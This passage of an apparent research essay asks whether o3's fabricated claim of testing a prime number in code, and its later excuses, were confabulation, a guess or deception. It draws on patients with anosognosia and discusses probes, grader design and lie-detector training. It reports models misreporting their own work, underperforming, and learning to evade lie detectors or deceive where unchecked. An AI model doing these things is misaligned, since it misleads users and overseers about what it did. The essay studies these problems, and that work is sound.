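| It had tested the number in code | The claim was false, since the model had no code tool | Read the reasoning from that turn | A plan to make the user trust an invented test means deception. An account of a test as if it had happened favours confabulation. Doubt that the reply leaves out points to a guess. |
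| It had made an error copying the number | No program had produced a number to copy, and the user had just shown that this one was not prime | Restore the earlier reasoning and ask again 20 times | Accurate accounts favour confabulation or a guess. Continued false accounts favour deception, unless the reasoning contains the same error. |
| It had closed the interpreter and lost the original number | There was no interpreter, but nobody had told the model so | Show the model a log stating that it has no code tool | Giving up the whole story fits confabulation, though a liar might do the same once exposed. A new excuse would call for a probe. |

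The transcript shows that o3 fabricated all three claims, but not that it deceived anyone. The evidence better supports confabulation for the two excuses, because o3 no longer had the reasoning behind its number but could still read its claim about a test.

The original claim is harder to judge because missing reasoning can't explain it. A guess presented as fact is at least as plausible as a confabulation, and deception remains possible, so the verdict should be "undetermined".

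Clinical assessments can also end in an indeterminate verdict. Erdodi (2022), in *Multivariate Models of Performance Validity*, combined several signs of feigned impairment in 452 adults and found that an indeterminate range between "pass" and "fail" was a legitimate third outcome.

### Can confabulation turn into deception?

Different parts of a conversation can receive different verdicts. A model might first fill a gap in good faith, then read a log showing that no code ran, and still insist that it ran a test. By Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition, the log is clear contextual evidence, so the model now believes that no test took place and its continued claim is a knowing falsehood. Shi and colleagues also allow for mixed cases, in which a weak representation of a goal influences an output that mostly results from training.

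Patients are a good test of this proposal because many of them also persist despite the evidence. Henry thought he had been married for four months. He knew he had four children, but explained this by saying they were adopted. People with visual neglect overlook things on one side, usually the left. According to *Visuospatial Neglect*, when asked how they could have missed every target on that side, some of them say that they were tired or that the task was boring.

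People who deny their own paralysis often claim to have made a movement even when faced with their failure to make it, as *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* reports. Some also appear to know at some level that they are paralysed. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* describes patients who deny that a limb is paralysed but avoid tasks that need it. Neurologists have argued about such cases for about a century. Joseph Babinski, who named the condition, already considered both a lack of knowledge and a motivated denial that protects the patient (Gainotti, 2026, *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*).

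The proposal that people who persist in a false claim despite the evidence must know it is false is too simple, because it would mean that Henry was lying about his children. Even knowledge that guides a patient's behaviour may not be available to the part of the mind that answers questions. Similarly, a model may have read a log without using it in its reply.

But the comparison with patients also has a limit. Brain damage may prevent a patient from taking in a correction, whereas an investigator can check whether a model has taken one in. Three conditions would justify a change of verdict partway through a conversation:

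1. The correction contradicts the fabricated claim itself. The user's remark that o3's number was divisible by 3 did not meet this condition.
2. Copies of the model, asked neutrally at that point in the conversation, correctly report what the correction says.
3. The model represents its next denial as false. A probe that has worked on similar claims should give a higher score after a relevant log than after an equally long log from another session.

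Suppose the probe's average score on the model's claims is 0.15 before the correction, 0.20 after the irrelevant log and 0.80 after the relevant one. The model probably began with a confabulation or a guess and then knowingly repeated a falsehood. To call that repetition deception, the investigator would still need evidence that the model did it to keep the user believing it. If the score instead stays at 0.20 after the relevant log, the model is more like Henry.

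This test is a new proposal, but the maths organism from step one suggests it could work. When Hollinsworth and colleagues added an example of the model underperforming to the context, their probe's AUC on the model's denials rose from 63% to 93%. Evidence in the context can evidently change how a model represents a denial.

On present evidence, this change did not happen in the prime number conversation, because nobody showed o3 that it had no interpreter.

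### What the verdict changes

If the model is confabulating, the developer should give it the information it lacks, for example by listing its tools in the context, keeping the tool log there or sending back its earlier reasoning. Arguing with the model does not fix the problem, because a model that accepts a correction may still repeat the error in its next conversation. Confrontation also meets resistance in human patients. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* notes that confabulating patients feel strongly that they are right and resist being confronted with the truth.

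Some information will always be missing, so the model also needs an incentive to admit ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training and evaluation reward guessing. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points, while "I don't know" scores zero. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess averages −0.8. They propose rescoring the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards instead of adding more tests for hallucination.

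This repair suits guesses presented as fact even better, because the model already has a doubt to report. OpenAI's confession training is one way to get the model to report it. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that in 11 of 12 evaluations, the trained model confessed at least half the time when it had misbehaved.

A deceptive model already has the information, so supplying more won't help. The developer has to change what training rewards, for example by letting the grader see the tool log, so that an invented test gets no reward. Training on honest answers can also help. In *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, Anthropic researchers studied models that stated things they believed to be false, and general honesty training raised the models' honesty from 27% to 65%. Rewarding a model for passing a lie detector is riskier, because it can produce either an honest model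 or one that evades the detector, depending on how many lies the detector catches and on the training method (Cundy and Gleave, 2025, *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*).

A developer doesn't have to wait for a verdict to address claims like o3's. A grader that checks the log and gives credit for "I did not run this" should reduce false claims under all three explanations. The verdict matters more for claims that no grader can check. After training with such a grader, a model that was filling gaps may admit gaps in those claims too, while a deceptive model may only learn which of its claims are checked.

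### The cost of each mistake

If a developer mistakes confabulation for deception, the model still lacks the information that would have prevented its false claims. Penalising those claims may teach it to avoid certain phrases, and training it against a lie detector could make the detector useless for finding real lies. The developer may also withhold a useful model for no good reason.

Mistaking deception for confabulation is worse when the model can do harm. The developer improves the model's access to information, sees fewer false claims where the log is visible, and concludes that the problem is solved. But the model can still deceive people where nobody checks, including about whether it has followed its safety instructions. Mistaking a guess for a confabulation does less harm, but the developer loses a warning that the model could have given.

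These costs determine how probable deception must be before a developer acts on it. Let F be the cost of treating an honest error as deception and M the cost of missing a deception. Treating the claim as deception is the better choice when its probability is above

F / (F + M)

For a chatbot that gives out prime numbers, a missed deception and a false accusation may be about equally harmful, so the threshold is 50%. For an agent that can change a company's files, a missed deception might be four times as harmful as a false accusation, so the threshold is 20%. In the two-test example, the probability of deception after the first result is 47%, which is high enough to treat the agent's claim as deception, but not the chatbot's. After the second result, the probability is 18%, just below the agent's threshold. The uncertainty in the likelihood ratios could easily put it above, so another independent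 test would be worth running.
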